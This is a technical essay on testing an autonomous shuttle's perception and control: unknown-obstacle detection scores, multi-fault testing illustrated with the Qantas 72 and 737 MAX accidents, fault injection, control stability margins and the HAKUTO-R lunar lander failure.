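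The *maximum softmax* score is 1 minus the largest class probability, so it is high when no class stands out. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. With three classes, an object that scores 2, 0 and 0 gets a top probability of 79 per cent. So does an object that scores 10, 8 and 8, although it matches every class much more strongly.

The *energy* score keeps that information:

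$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

It is −2.2 for the first object and −10.2 for the second. The higher value marks the first object as more likely to be unknown.

*Feature distance* works on the model's internal description of the object, a list of numbers $z$, and measures how far it lies from the average $\mu_k$ of the nearest known class. The usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each direction by how much the known classes vary in it, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

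$$D^2 = \min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

None of the three can help if the model gives an armchair the same features as asphalt.

### How good the detectors are

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. FPR95 (false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection) is the share of ordinary pixels the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of the unknown ones.

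A poor detector can still have a good AUROC, because unknown objects are rare. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a baseline with an AUROC of 90.9 per cent on lidar road hazards, but an FPR95 of 37.3 per cent and an average precision (AP) of only 6.9 per cent. AP measures the share of flagged points that really are unknown, averaged over thresholds, and is more informative than AUROC when unknown objects are rare.

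Detectors have improved greatly on camera images. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the older scores for RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 internet photographs. Maximum softmax had an AP of 15.7 per cent and an FPR95 of 71.4 per cent, and feature distance did slightly worse on both. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares recent methods, including its own method (LARAD), PixOOD, and the one introduced in *OoDDINO* (2025). For each benchmark, the table gives the 2025 or 2026 entry with the highest AP. SMIYC stands for Segment Me If You Can.

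| Benchmark | Method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC, varied anomalies | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 |
| SMIYC, small road obstacles | OoDDINO | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| RoadAnomaly | PixOOD | 96.4 | 4.3 |
| Fishyscapes, Lost & Found | PixOOD | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| Fishyscapes, synthetic objects | LARAD | 98.0 | 0.04 |

No method performs best on every benchmark. LARAD learns where objects belong from over 6,000 training images that show ordinary background objects, such as bins, in the road. This helps it distinguish a dangerous traffic cone in a lane from a harmless one at the kerb. But on Lost & Found, which has many tiny, isolated objects, LARAD's AP falls to 77.8 per cent and its FPR95 rises to 11.6 per cent. Mu and colleagues attribute this to LARAD's reliance on layout. They also show it flagging a carriage and some distant mountains.

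A detector with a low FPR95 can still wrongly flag many pixels. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and a thousand of them belong to an unknown object. At an FPR95 of 2.5 per cent, the detector correctly flags 950 of those pixels and wrongly flags about 25,000 others.

Results for 3D data are much weaker. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which presents a set of lidar recordings of real road hazards, reports a significant gap between 2D and 3D detection. Li and colleagues reached an AP of 61.3 per cent on the STU test recordings, more than ten times the previous best. For occupancy grids, Zhang, Duan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 65.5 per cent, not far above chance, in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025). Their 2026 method, ProOOD, gained 19 points on a measure similar to AP. Good results on camera benchmarks are therefore not sufficient evidence that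 a shuttle relying mainly on lidar will detect unfamiliar obstacles.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, often from the web, so it may recognise an armchair even if no driving dataset contains one. Developers use such models in two ways.

One approach is to improve an ordinary detector with CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can confirm that a strange patch is only sky or vegetation. With this method, He and colleagues reached an AP of 95.1 per cent and an FPR95 of 3.5 per cent on the SMIYC anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8 per cent and an FPR95 of 2.9 per cent without retraining.

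The other way is to have a larger model describe the scene and judge the danger. This is harder, because a strange object can be harmless and a familiar one dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) tested whether models could tell strangeness from danger. Google's Gemini models and GPT-4.1 did best, but the lowest error rate was still 0.23. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which used road scenes from Bangladesh, found that all the models it tested were weak at anticipating hazards that had not yet developed.

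Speed is also a problem. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested models as lookouts for ships. In a test with unusual signs, GPT-5 on its lightest reasoning setting scored 0.99 out of 1 for awareness but took about 7 seconds. A ship may have that long to respond, but the shuttle covers 70 m in that time. Newer or smaller models may well be faster, but for now such a model seems better suited to advising a shuttle that has already stopped than to deciding whether it should brake.

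### Designing the test

Developers can begin by retraining the perception model without one class of object, such as wheelchairs, and then testing it on that class. Repeating this for each class shows how well the training method handles unfamiliar objects. But the retrained models are not the one that will go into service. To test that model, an independent team should choose objects that the developers have not seen and so could not have tuned the system to.

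Objects the controller has never seen are hard to find. Li and colleagues note that the unlabelled parts of driving data contain many rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and that detectors trained to treat those as "unknown" may memorise them. A bin is therefore a poor test object. If the shuttle uses a model trained on web images, the team can't keep armchairs out of the training data either, and may have to build a new kind of object, such as a foam sculpture. Once the developers have seen the test result, that object is no longer held out, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

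The STU recordings include buckets, chairs and surfboards that researchers placed on purpose. The shuttle team can do the same with soft props on a tow line, varying four properties.

| Property | Variants | Weakness it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Height of top edge | 10, 30, 60 and 120 cm | software removes low objects along with the ground |
| Reflectivity | matt black, plain cloth, mirror | few or misleading laser returns |
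| Overhang | solid to the ground, on thin legs, hung with a gap below | the space underneath looks drivable |
| Motion | still, crossing at 1.4 m/s, stopping and starting | no forecast without a class |

Covering every pair of variants, as with the ODD attributes, takes about fifteen of the 108 combinations. A black bar hung at chest height roughly reproduces the gates Waymo's cars encountered. A prop that turns as it crosses, so that its outline keeps changing, roughly reproduces the conditions of the Tempe crash.

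The team should add known objects in odd positions, since Cummings notes that vision software may not recognise a motorcycle lying on its side. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) suggests stranger obstacles, including a large panel placed across the road with a realistic picture of a road on it. Some trials should also use harmless things, such as steam, a drifting plastic bag or a branch well above the roof, because otherwise a shuttle that brakes for everything would get a perfect score.

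For each run, the team should log the output of every step, as in the NTSB's timeline, and count how often the obstacle's label changes. It should score detection and action separately. If the shuttle flags the prop and keeps going, the fault probably lies in prediction or planning. If it stops without flagging anything unusual, it may have misclassified a chair as a pedestrian. That run was safe, but the shuttle might classify a different chair as road surface. The main score should be the action score, based on whether the shuttle stopped, how much room it had to spare, and how much of the available grip it used. Even if the shuttle passes a few runs in a row with one prop, its failure rate could still be fairly high.

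### What false alarms cost

The developers could make the shuttle stop for almost any prop by lowering the detection threshold far enough. But it would then also brake for shadows, and that braking can throw standing passengers to the floor or cause a cyclist to run into the shuttle from behind.

If the detector examines 10 frames a second and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of them, it will raise six false alarms a minute, more than passengers would tolerate. The obvious remedy is to brake only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three together would be 0.01³, or one in a million. A million frames take about 28 hours, so the shuttle would brake needlessly about once in that time.

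But the frames are not independent. A shadow that causes a false detection in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false frame has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, while the overall rate stays at 1 per cent. False frames then come in runs averaging five frames, and a new run begins about every 50 seconds. Of these runs, 64 per cent last at least three frames, so the shuttle brakes for nothing about every 78 seconds. The team therefore has to measure false braking on long drives along the real route. It can't calculate the rate from single frames, let alone from a benchmark's FPR95, which is measured over pixels.

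Waiting for two more frames also adds 2 m to the stopping distance, because the shuttle travels at 10 m/s for another 0.2 seconds. On dry asphalt it can still stop in time, but at the lowest grip its ODD allows, it now hits the obstacle at 3.3 m/s. The detector can also miss a real object in some frames. If it catches an object in 95 per cent of frames, and misses are independent, about one approach in seven will need more than the first three frames.

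A graded response avoids some of this. The shuttle can slow slightly at the first flagged frame and brake fully if the next two are also flagged, so a false alarm causes a slight slowdown instead of an emergency stop. Uber's experience after Tempe suggests waiting may be less necessary than developers fear. When it removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, though it was by then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h).

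## Testing with several malfunctions at once

The trials with foam props use a shuttle that is in working order. In service its parts wear, its windows get dirty and its messages arrive late, and eventually two of these problems occur on the same trip. Developers usually look for faults with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the vehicle. A team can do this for every part of the shuttle, find every effect tolerable, and still miss a collision that happens only when two failures coincide.

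### How one fault changes the effect of another

Suppose the shuttle's software compares the front camera with the laser scanner and stops the shuttle if they disagree about whether the path is clear. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty path, the scanner still detects a pedestrian ahead, so the shuttle stops. If mud covers the scanner and it returns nothing, the camera still shows the pedestrian, and the shuttle stops. If both faults occur together, both sensors indicate an empty path and the shuttle drives on. Each fault masks the other, so a team that tested them only one at a time would have found no problem with the comparison.

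A fault can also stay hidden because the backup works. If the left wheel-speed sensor fails and the software switches to the one on the right without alerting anyone, the ride feels normal, and the shuttle may run for months without a spare. Some test runs should therefore start with a fault present, and the team should check whether anybody would have been warned about it.

Even a correct response to one fault can make another worse. The shuttle is electric and can slow down with its motor as well as its brakes. If one of its two brake circuits leaks, the software relies more on the motor. If the battery overheats, the software disconnects it, which is sensible but also takes away the motor. A shuttle with a leaking circuit therefore loses its substitute brake just when it needs to stop. The order matters too. If the battery overheats first, the shuttle may already have stopped on two good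 circuits by the time the leak begins. (A Cruise robotaxi made the consequences of a 2023 collision worse in a similar way, by pulling over afterwards.)

### Common cause and the beta factor

The standard defence is redundancy, such as fitting two sensors where one would do. Suppose each of the shuttle's two obstacle sensors fails once in 10,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips (10,000 × 10,000).

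A common cause is a single event that disables several parts engineers had assumed would fail independently. Two sensors may draw power from the same fuse, be covered by the same splash of mud, or receive the same wrong calibration in a software update. A city-wide power cut can be a common cause of failure across a whole fleet of robotaxis.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both, and that the rest are independent. If each sensor fails with probability p per trip, then

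$$P_{both} \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2$$

With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, the shared term is 5 in a million and the independent term is about 0.009 in a million. Both sensors fail together about once in 200,000 trips, which is 500 times the rate estimated by assuming independence. A fleet of 100 shuttles making 20 trips a day each would average one double failure every 137 years if the failures were independent, but three or four a year with the shared cause.

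Because the shared term dominates, adding a third sensor of the same kind hardly helps if the same event disables all three. Better sensors also help less than they would if all failures were independent, because halving p cuts the independent term to a quarter of its value but the shared term only to half.

Engineers rarely observe enough double failures to measure β, so they usually choose it by judgement or from a checklist about how separate and how different the parts are. The 5 per cent here is illustrative, but even 1 per cent would raise the rate a hundredfold, so a claim of independence needs evidence. A test team can do little to measure β, but it can look for the shared causes that contribute to it. It can trace both sensors' cables to where they meet, check which software they share, and then cut the shared supply or corrupt the shared calibration file. Disconnecting both sensors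 by hand would show how the shuttle copes with losing them, but not that one blown fuse could disable both.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigator, traces the event to a flaw in how the flight-control computers handled the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

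The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle, each with its own sensor. For most other measurements the computers used the middle of three values, so one bad unit could do little harm. But two of the angle sensors sat close together on the right of the fuselage. In some situations, such as a sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way, and the computers would then reject the correct one on the left. This happened in December 1991, when the right-hand sensors were briefly wrong together during a test flight of the closely related A340. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

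The new algorithm averaged the left sensor and one right-hand sensor, and used the third for comparison. It had three rules for bad data:

- If either averaged value strayed too far from the middle of the three, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
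- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next readings without comparing them.

A false spike shorter than 1 second therefore started the 1.2-second wait but did not make the computers reject the unit. If another spike was present when the wait ended, the computers accepted it. On Flight 72, the faulty unit sent 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°. The average was about 26°. The computers treated this as an impending stall and commanded 10° of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

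Each of the aircraft's three primary flight-control computers had two channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for the two channels. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the flaw. After the pitch-down, a small timing difference between the channels led one computer to detect a fault and hand over control. Less than three minutes later, a different computer running the same algorithm pitched the nose down again.

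Airbus's safety assessment had listed this outcome, a pitch-down caused by a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. The analysts found only one way it could happen, which was for two units to give wrong data at the same time, and they calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them, but it could not handle two spikes from the same unit a certain interval apart. Counting only broken parts would therefore have classed this case as a single fault, although it took two separate events to cause harm.

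The ATSB thinks engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically tried every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially at the transitions between modes. It accepts that this would be a large task for a whole flight-control system but considers it more reasonable for one small change. For example, a tester could inject two 0.4-second spikes and vary the time between their starts from 0.2 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.2. This would take only fifteen runs, and in the run where the starts are 1 second apart, the second spike would be present when the wait ends. Airbus already had a simulator in which engineers could inject sensor values, but they had no reason to try two spikes because the supplier's FMEA had not mentioned repeated spikes and Airbus had never seen them happen.

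Ordinary operation was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes during a half-hour period, with no reported effect on the flight path. The computers could well have passed a test that fed them random spikes for half an hour.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Boeing's analysts considered the malfunction that later brought down two 737 MAX aircraft and tested it with pilots in a simulator. The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

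In September 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* described how Boeing had tested for this hazard. Engineers made the simulator's stabilizer move at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause this movement in service. In the real aircraft, that failure also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews had to find the right procedure while dealing with all these warnings.

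Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to examine the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause. This approach has some merit, because a test of the effect alone also represents causes that nobody has listed. But pilots respond to everything they see and hear, and the test left out most of those cues.

The simulated malfunction also did not repeat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing expected crews to deal with a malfunction within three seconds and never considered that MCAS might activate several times. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations.

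A different crew had the same sensor error on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the pattern, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched it off, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The electric trim later seems to have been on again, and MCAS activated once more. Three crews responded in three different ways to much the same failure, so a few successful simulator sessions could not have established how crews in general would respond.

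The test also affected how much further analysis Boeing did. Boeing assumed the pilots would respond promptly and rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". AirInsight, an aviation site, quotes the Indonesian report's conclusion that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. The simplified test had supported the rating, and a more rigorous analysis might have shown that the test was too simple.

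The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure can cause whenever they assume that pilots will respond correctly. The same applies to assumptions about the shuttle's remote operator. If an engineer triggers false braking with a hidden button, the operator sees only that the shuttle has stopped. A faulty wheel-speed sensor could cause the same braking along with a wrong speed on the screen, a drifting position on the map and doors that won't open. The team should corrupt the sensor, let it cause the other symptoms, and use operators who don't know what will happen.

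### Choosing the combinations

If the shuttle's register of assumptions leads to a list of 40 possible faults, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Either fault in a pair can come first, which makes 1,560 ordered pairs, and testing each with five time gaps between the faults takes 7,800 runs. At two minutes per run, one simulator would need 260 hours. Triples have six possible orders and five values for each of the two gaps, so they would take almost 1.5 million runs, or more than five years on the same simulator. Ten days on a track at 40 runs a day would allow 400 runs.

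The team can shorten the list by asking, for each fault, how the shuttle responds and which parts that response needs. The response to a leaking brake circuit needs the motor, the battery and the other circuit. The team should therefore test a fault in any of these after the leak, but probably does not need to test a broken door light. If each response relies on parts with six possible faults between them, 240 ordered pairs remain. The team should add pairs that could defeat the same cross-check, like the frozen camera and the muddy scanner, and pairs with a shared cause. This selection depends on the analysts knowing what each response relies on, so a random sample of the discarded pairs is also worth testing.

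A more mechanical way to reduce the number of tests is to choose them so that every pair of values appears in at least one, as with the ODD attributes and the props. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. A stronger array includes every triple. Here is a covering array of pairs for four shuttle components, each with one good state and two faulty ones.

| Test | Camera | Scanner | Wheel speed | Radio |
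|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good | good |
| 2 | good | dead | stuck | late |
| 3 | good | misaligned | noisy | lost |
| 4 | frozen | good | stuck | lost |
| 5 | frozen | dead | noisy | good |
| 6 | frozen | misaligned | good | late |
| 7 | dirty | good | noisy | late |
| 8 | dirty | dead | good | lost |
| 9 | dirty | misaligned | stuck | good |

Testing all combinations would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs, but these nine include every pair. For example, test 5 combines a frozen camera with a dead scanner, and test 4 combines a stuck wheel-speed reading with a lost radio link.

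But every test after the first contains three faults. If the shuttle stops as soon as its scanner dies, test 2 reveals little about how a stuck wheel-speed reading combines with a late radio message. The problem gets worse with longer lists of faults. When each of 40 faults is either present or absent, nine tests can include all 780 pairs, but they would have to switch on about twenty faults at a time, and the shuttle would presumably not leave the depot. For the four components above, it is safer to run each of the 8 single faults and 24 pairs as a separate test. Covering arrays are more useful for varying the conditions around each pair, such as speed, slope, grip and passenger load, because those don't make the shuttle stop.

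The case for testing small combinations rests largely on work at NIST, the US standards institute. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used failure reports to count how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One or two conditions triggered 97 per cent of the failures in medical devices, 93 per cent in a NASA database system, 76 per cent in a web browser and 70 per cent in a web server. None of the failures needed more than six. If that holds generally, tests of all pairs find most such failures, and tests of all four-way combinations find nearly all.

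It is unclear how well the finding applies to vehicles. The counts include only failures that somebody noticed and reported in enough detail, and they mostly cover which values were present and rarely when they occurred. Flight 72 would probably count as a failure with one condition, a spike from one unit, and a test with one spike would have covered that condition and passed. An array covers order and timing only if the testers add them as columns and choose the right values.

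The software's timers are a good source of values for the gaps between malfunctions. Airbus's algorithm had timers of 1 second and 1.2 seconds, and a tester who tried gaps just below, at and just above each would have come very close to the failure. The shuttle waits three camera frames, or 0.3 seconds, before it brakes for an unknown object, and allows 0.5 seconds for a radio reply. Gaps around those times deserve a column in the test table. A learned search over sequences of events can try timings that no one would think to put in the table.

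### Injecting the faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a system to see how it responds. Testers can do this at several points between the sensor and the wheels.

| Level | Faults to inject | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | frozen, missing, noisy or slightly wrong readings | wheel speed reads 10% low |
| Message | late, repeated, lost, reordered or mislabelled data | an old obstacle list arrives with a new time stamp |
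| Actuator | weak, slow or stuck response to a command | brakes deliver 60% of the commanded force |

Testers also have to choose the size of the error. Software often has a check that rejects extreme values, so a larger error can do less harm. If the false average on Flight 72 had exceeded 30°, the flight-control system would have switched to a simpler mode and turned off one of its two nose-down mechanisms, making the dive gentler. A wheel-speed reading that is 10 per cent low could be more dangerous to the shuttle than one of zero, because the software may accept it. Mislabelled data is also a realistic fault. The ATSB concluded that many of the false spikes arose when the unit's processor attached one measurement's label to another's value.

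Carnegie Mellon University ran one of the longest programmes of this kind, called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). As Koopman and Wagner (2016) explain in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, the testers keep a dictionary for each type of data, containing ordinary values and exceptional ones, such as infinity or an empty list. A program sends random combinations of these values to the software's interfaces, while a separate monitor checks whether the system breaks a safety rule. The tests found software that failed when its clock ran backwards, accepted stale data, or ran out of memory when a list of obstacles grew too long. According to Koopman and Wagner, the method commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, and can reveal that a system lacks redundancy it needs.

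*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison et al., 2018) reports the results of five years of this work. The team tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries, found hundreds of bugs, and analysed more than 150 of them. Such bugs were therefore common in the software of that period, but the counts don't measure how many would have led to a collision.

Random injection is less effective for finding faults that cause crashes, because most faults do no harm at most moments. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha et al., 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool that searches for the harmful ones. DriveFI calculates a car's safety margin, which is the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. It predicts which faults at which moments would use up that margin with a Bayesian network, a model of how likely a change in one quantity is to affect others.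 It then injects those faults in a simulator to check the predictions. On driving software from Nvidia and Baidu, it found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. For the shuttle, this suggests injecting a brake fault when grip is poor and an obstacle is 20 m ahead, where the margin is only 0.4 m, instead of on an empty road. However, DriveFI may skip a fault whose effects its model does not represent.

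More recent work injects faults at a higher level, in the vehicle's plans. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted the commands that tell a simulated car where to go, so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or took too long to finish. They describe each fault by its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard, which is also a good format for a test team's fault list. They then compared several runtime monitors over 108 runs each.

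| Set-up | Runs that detected the mission fault | Runs that completed the mission |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, a monitor for driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor that predicts the mission ahead | 59% | 73% |

The driving-safety monitor missed every mission fault because it checked for dangers such as collisions, and a car can skip a checkpoint without hitting anything. The monitor that tracked the current mission state detected faults, but often too late to save the mission, so the car completed no more runs than it did without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri used a simplified simulator and did not combine these faults with failed sensors or brakes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a real vehicle would perform with several malfunctions.

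There is little published guidance on such combinations. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and notes that failures often emerge from interactions among components. It counts 43 papers on simulation testing but only seven on integration tests, which check how components work together.

A team testing the shuttle will therefore have to set many of its own pass criteria. For each pair of faults, the team should record when the shuttle detected each one, what it did in response, and where it ended up. A run should count as a failure if the shuttle detects both faults only after it has turned into a closed street. The team should also repeat each run, because Koopman and Wagner warn that planners that use random numbers may behave differently from one run to the next.

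## Testing in environments that change

Even a shuttle with no faults has to cope with change. Some changes alter how the shuttle responds to commands. Twelve passengers make it heavier, its brake pads wear, wet leaves reduce its grip, and a busy computer sends commands later than it used to. Other changes alter only the place the shuttle drives through, so that an assumption in its software about terrain, water or traffic stops being true. Engineers can often calculate how much change in the shuttle a controller will tolerate, but they rarely have a formula for changes in its surroundings.

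### A correction that arrives late

Suppose the shuttle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and its software steers it back at a speed proportional to x. Sensing and computing take time, so the software works from a position that is d seconds old:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-d)$$

The gain k sets how strongly the shuttle corrects an error. With k = 2 per second, an error of 10 cm produces a sideways speed of 20 cm/s. If the delay d is long, the shuttle goes on correcting an error it has already removed, overshoots the centre, and has to come back. These swings die out only if k times d is below π/2, or about 1.57.

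That number comes from the boundary case, where the swings neither grow nor shrink, so x = cos ωt. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin ωt, and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωd). As the delay grows, the two sides first match when ω = k and ωd = π/2, which means each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Substituting k for ω gives kd = π/2.

With k = 2, a delay of 0.3 s is safe, because kd is 0.6. A delay of 0.9 s makes kd 1.8, and the shuttle swings wider and wider. The stability margin is how far conditions can move before the loop becomes unstable. Starting from a delay of 0.3 s, the delay could grow by 0.49 s, or the gain could become 2.6 times as large, before that happens.

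| Delay | k × d | Size of the swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 0.6 | halves every 0.3 s |
| 0.60 s | 1.2 | halves every 2.2 s |
| 0.70 s | 1.4 | halves every 5.9 s |
| 0.75 s | 1.5 | halves every 16 s |
| 0.90 s | 1.8 | doubles every 6.4 s |

The shuttle would pass in the first four rows if the test checked only whether it returns to the centre. A tester who also recorded how long the return takes would see that time rise fiftyfold before anything went wrong. The test in the last row needs a long enough run to reveal the failure, because after 5 seconds a 10 cm swing has grown only to about 17 cm, which looks like slightly imprecise steering.

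### Optimal, with almost no margin

A controller can be optimal for its model and still have hardly any margin for error in that model. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design is a standard way to calculate an optimal controller. The engineer supplies a linear model of the machine, the strength of the random noise, and the relative weight of accuracy and control effort. LQG then finds the controller that minimizes the average weighted sum of squared error and squared control effort. Since sensors don't measure everything, the controller includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities from the noisy measurements.

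Engineers already knew that the version without a filter, for machines whose full state they could measure, had a guaranteed margin. The machine's response to commands could fall to half its modelled strength, or rise by any amount, and the loop would stay stable. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a counterexample that LQG controllers have no such guarantee. He took a machine with two internal states and multiplied every command by a factor m, which is 1 when the actuator is exactly as strong as the model assumes. One condition for stability is

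$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{gh}, \qquad g = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \quad h = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

where q is the weight on accuracy and σ the assumed noise. With both set to 1, an actuator 6 per cent stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable, and so does one 8 per cent weaker. With both set to 1,000, an excess of less than a tenth of a per cent is enough. Awkwardly, engineers had regarded a larger assumed noise as a way to make a design *less* sensitive to such errors.

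The LQG method doesn't guarantee comfortable margins, though many LQG controllers have them, so engineers have to measure the margin of each design. This is easy in a simulator. The shuttle team can multiply every steering and braking command by factors increasingly above and below 1, then separately add delay, and note in each case where the swings stop dying out. The same test works on a learned controller, for which nobody has a formula.

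### Gains that drift

When nobody knows in advance how heavy the load or how slippery the surface will be, a controller that adjusts its own gains seems an obvious remedy. This is called adaptive control. Hussain notes in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* that it has given high-performance aircraft nearly uniform behaviour across their range of flight conditions, even when engineers knew little about the aerodynamics.

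By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of successive lags between a command and its effect. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated cases where that assumption is slightly wrong. They used a controller designed for a machine with one slow lag, then added fast, well-damped dynamics to the machine. For slow movements, the added dynamics act like an extra delay of about 0.13 s.

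The controller compares the machine's output with that of a reference model and changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error times a measured signal. If a small vibration enters both, their product doesn't average out to zero:

$$\text{average of } (b + c\sin\omega t)\cdot a\sin(\omega t+\varphi) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,ac\cos\varphi$$

Unless the two are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, the gain therefore drifts in one direction for as long as the vibration lasts, even though the machine has not changed. Eventually the gain becomes too high for the delay the designer left out, much as kd passes its limit in the steering loop. The runs below all used the same simulated machine, with t in seconds.

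| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| zero | constant 3.0 | output settles with an error for a long time, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second the machine responds half a cycle late, so each correction pushes the wrong way. This failure happens quickly, and a designer can partly avoid it by restricting the commands. The failures in the last two rows are harder to detect in a test, because the output looks normal while a gain drifts out of range. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, so a vibration one tenth as strong takes a hundred times as long to cause instability, and a ten-minute test could easily end first.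 Testers can catch these failures by logging the gains as well as the output and treating a steady drift as a failed run.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the day weren't a serious practical alternative to other methods, but that conclusion is now dated. According to a 2021 timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society, researchers modified the algorithms to counter the instability, industry came to use adaptive control widely, and adaptive systems eventually gained guaranteed margins. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues solve the instability problem by keeping the gains within set limits, but their guarantee covers only linear machines that don't change over time and have sensors that can measure their full state. It doesn't cover a shuttle whose tyres have begun to slide, because the shuttle's behaviour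 is not linear.

### A crater rim on the Moon

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, upright and under control, about 5 km above the surface of the Moon. Its software estimated that it had reached the surface. The lander kept descending at about walking pace until its fuel ran out, then fell and, according to SpaceNews, hit the ground at more than 100 m/s.

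The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. According to ispace (2023), the craft flew over the rim of a crater on the way to the landing site, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply. But the software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from the estimate, because it was designed on the assumption that such a reading meant the sensor had failed. It kept rejecting readings after the craft passed the rim. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure."

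The lander's software rejected a true reading, whereas the computers on Qantas Flight 72 accepted a false one. A looser filter is less likely to reject a true reading at a cliff, but more likely to accept a false one from a broken sensor. At the instant of the jump, a filter that measures only the gap cannot distinguish a 3 km cliff from a 3 km sensor error. A test team therefore has to simulate both, with jumps of the same size, and check that the lander survives each.

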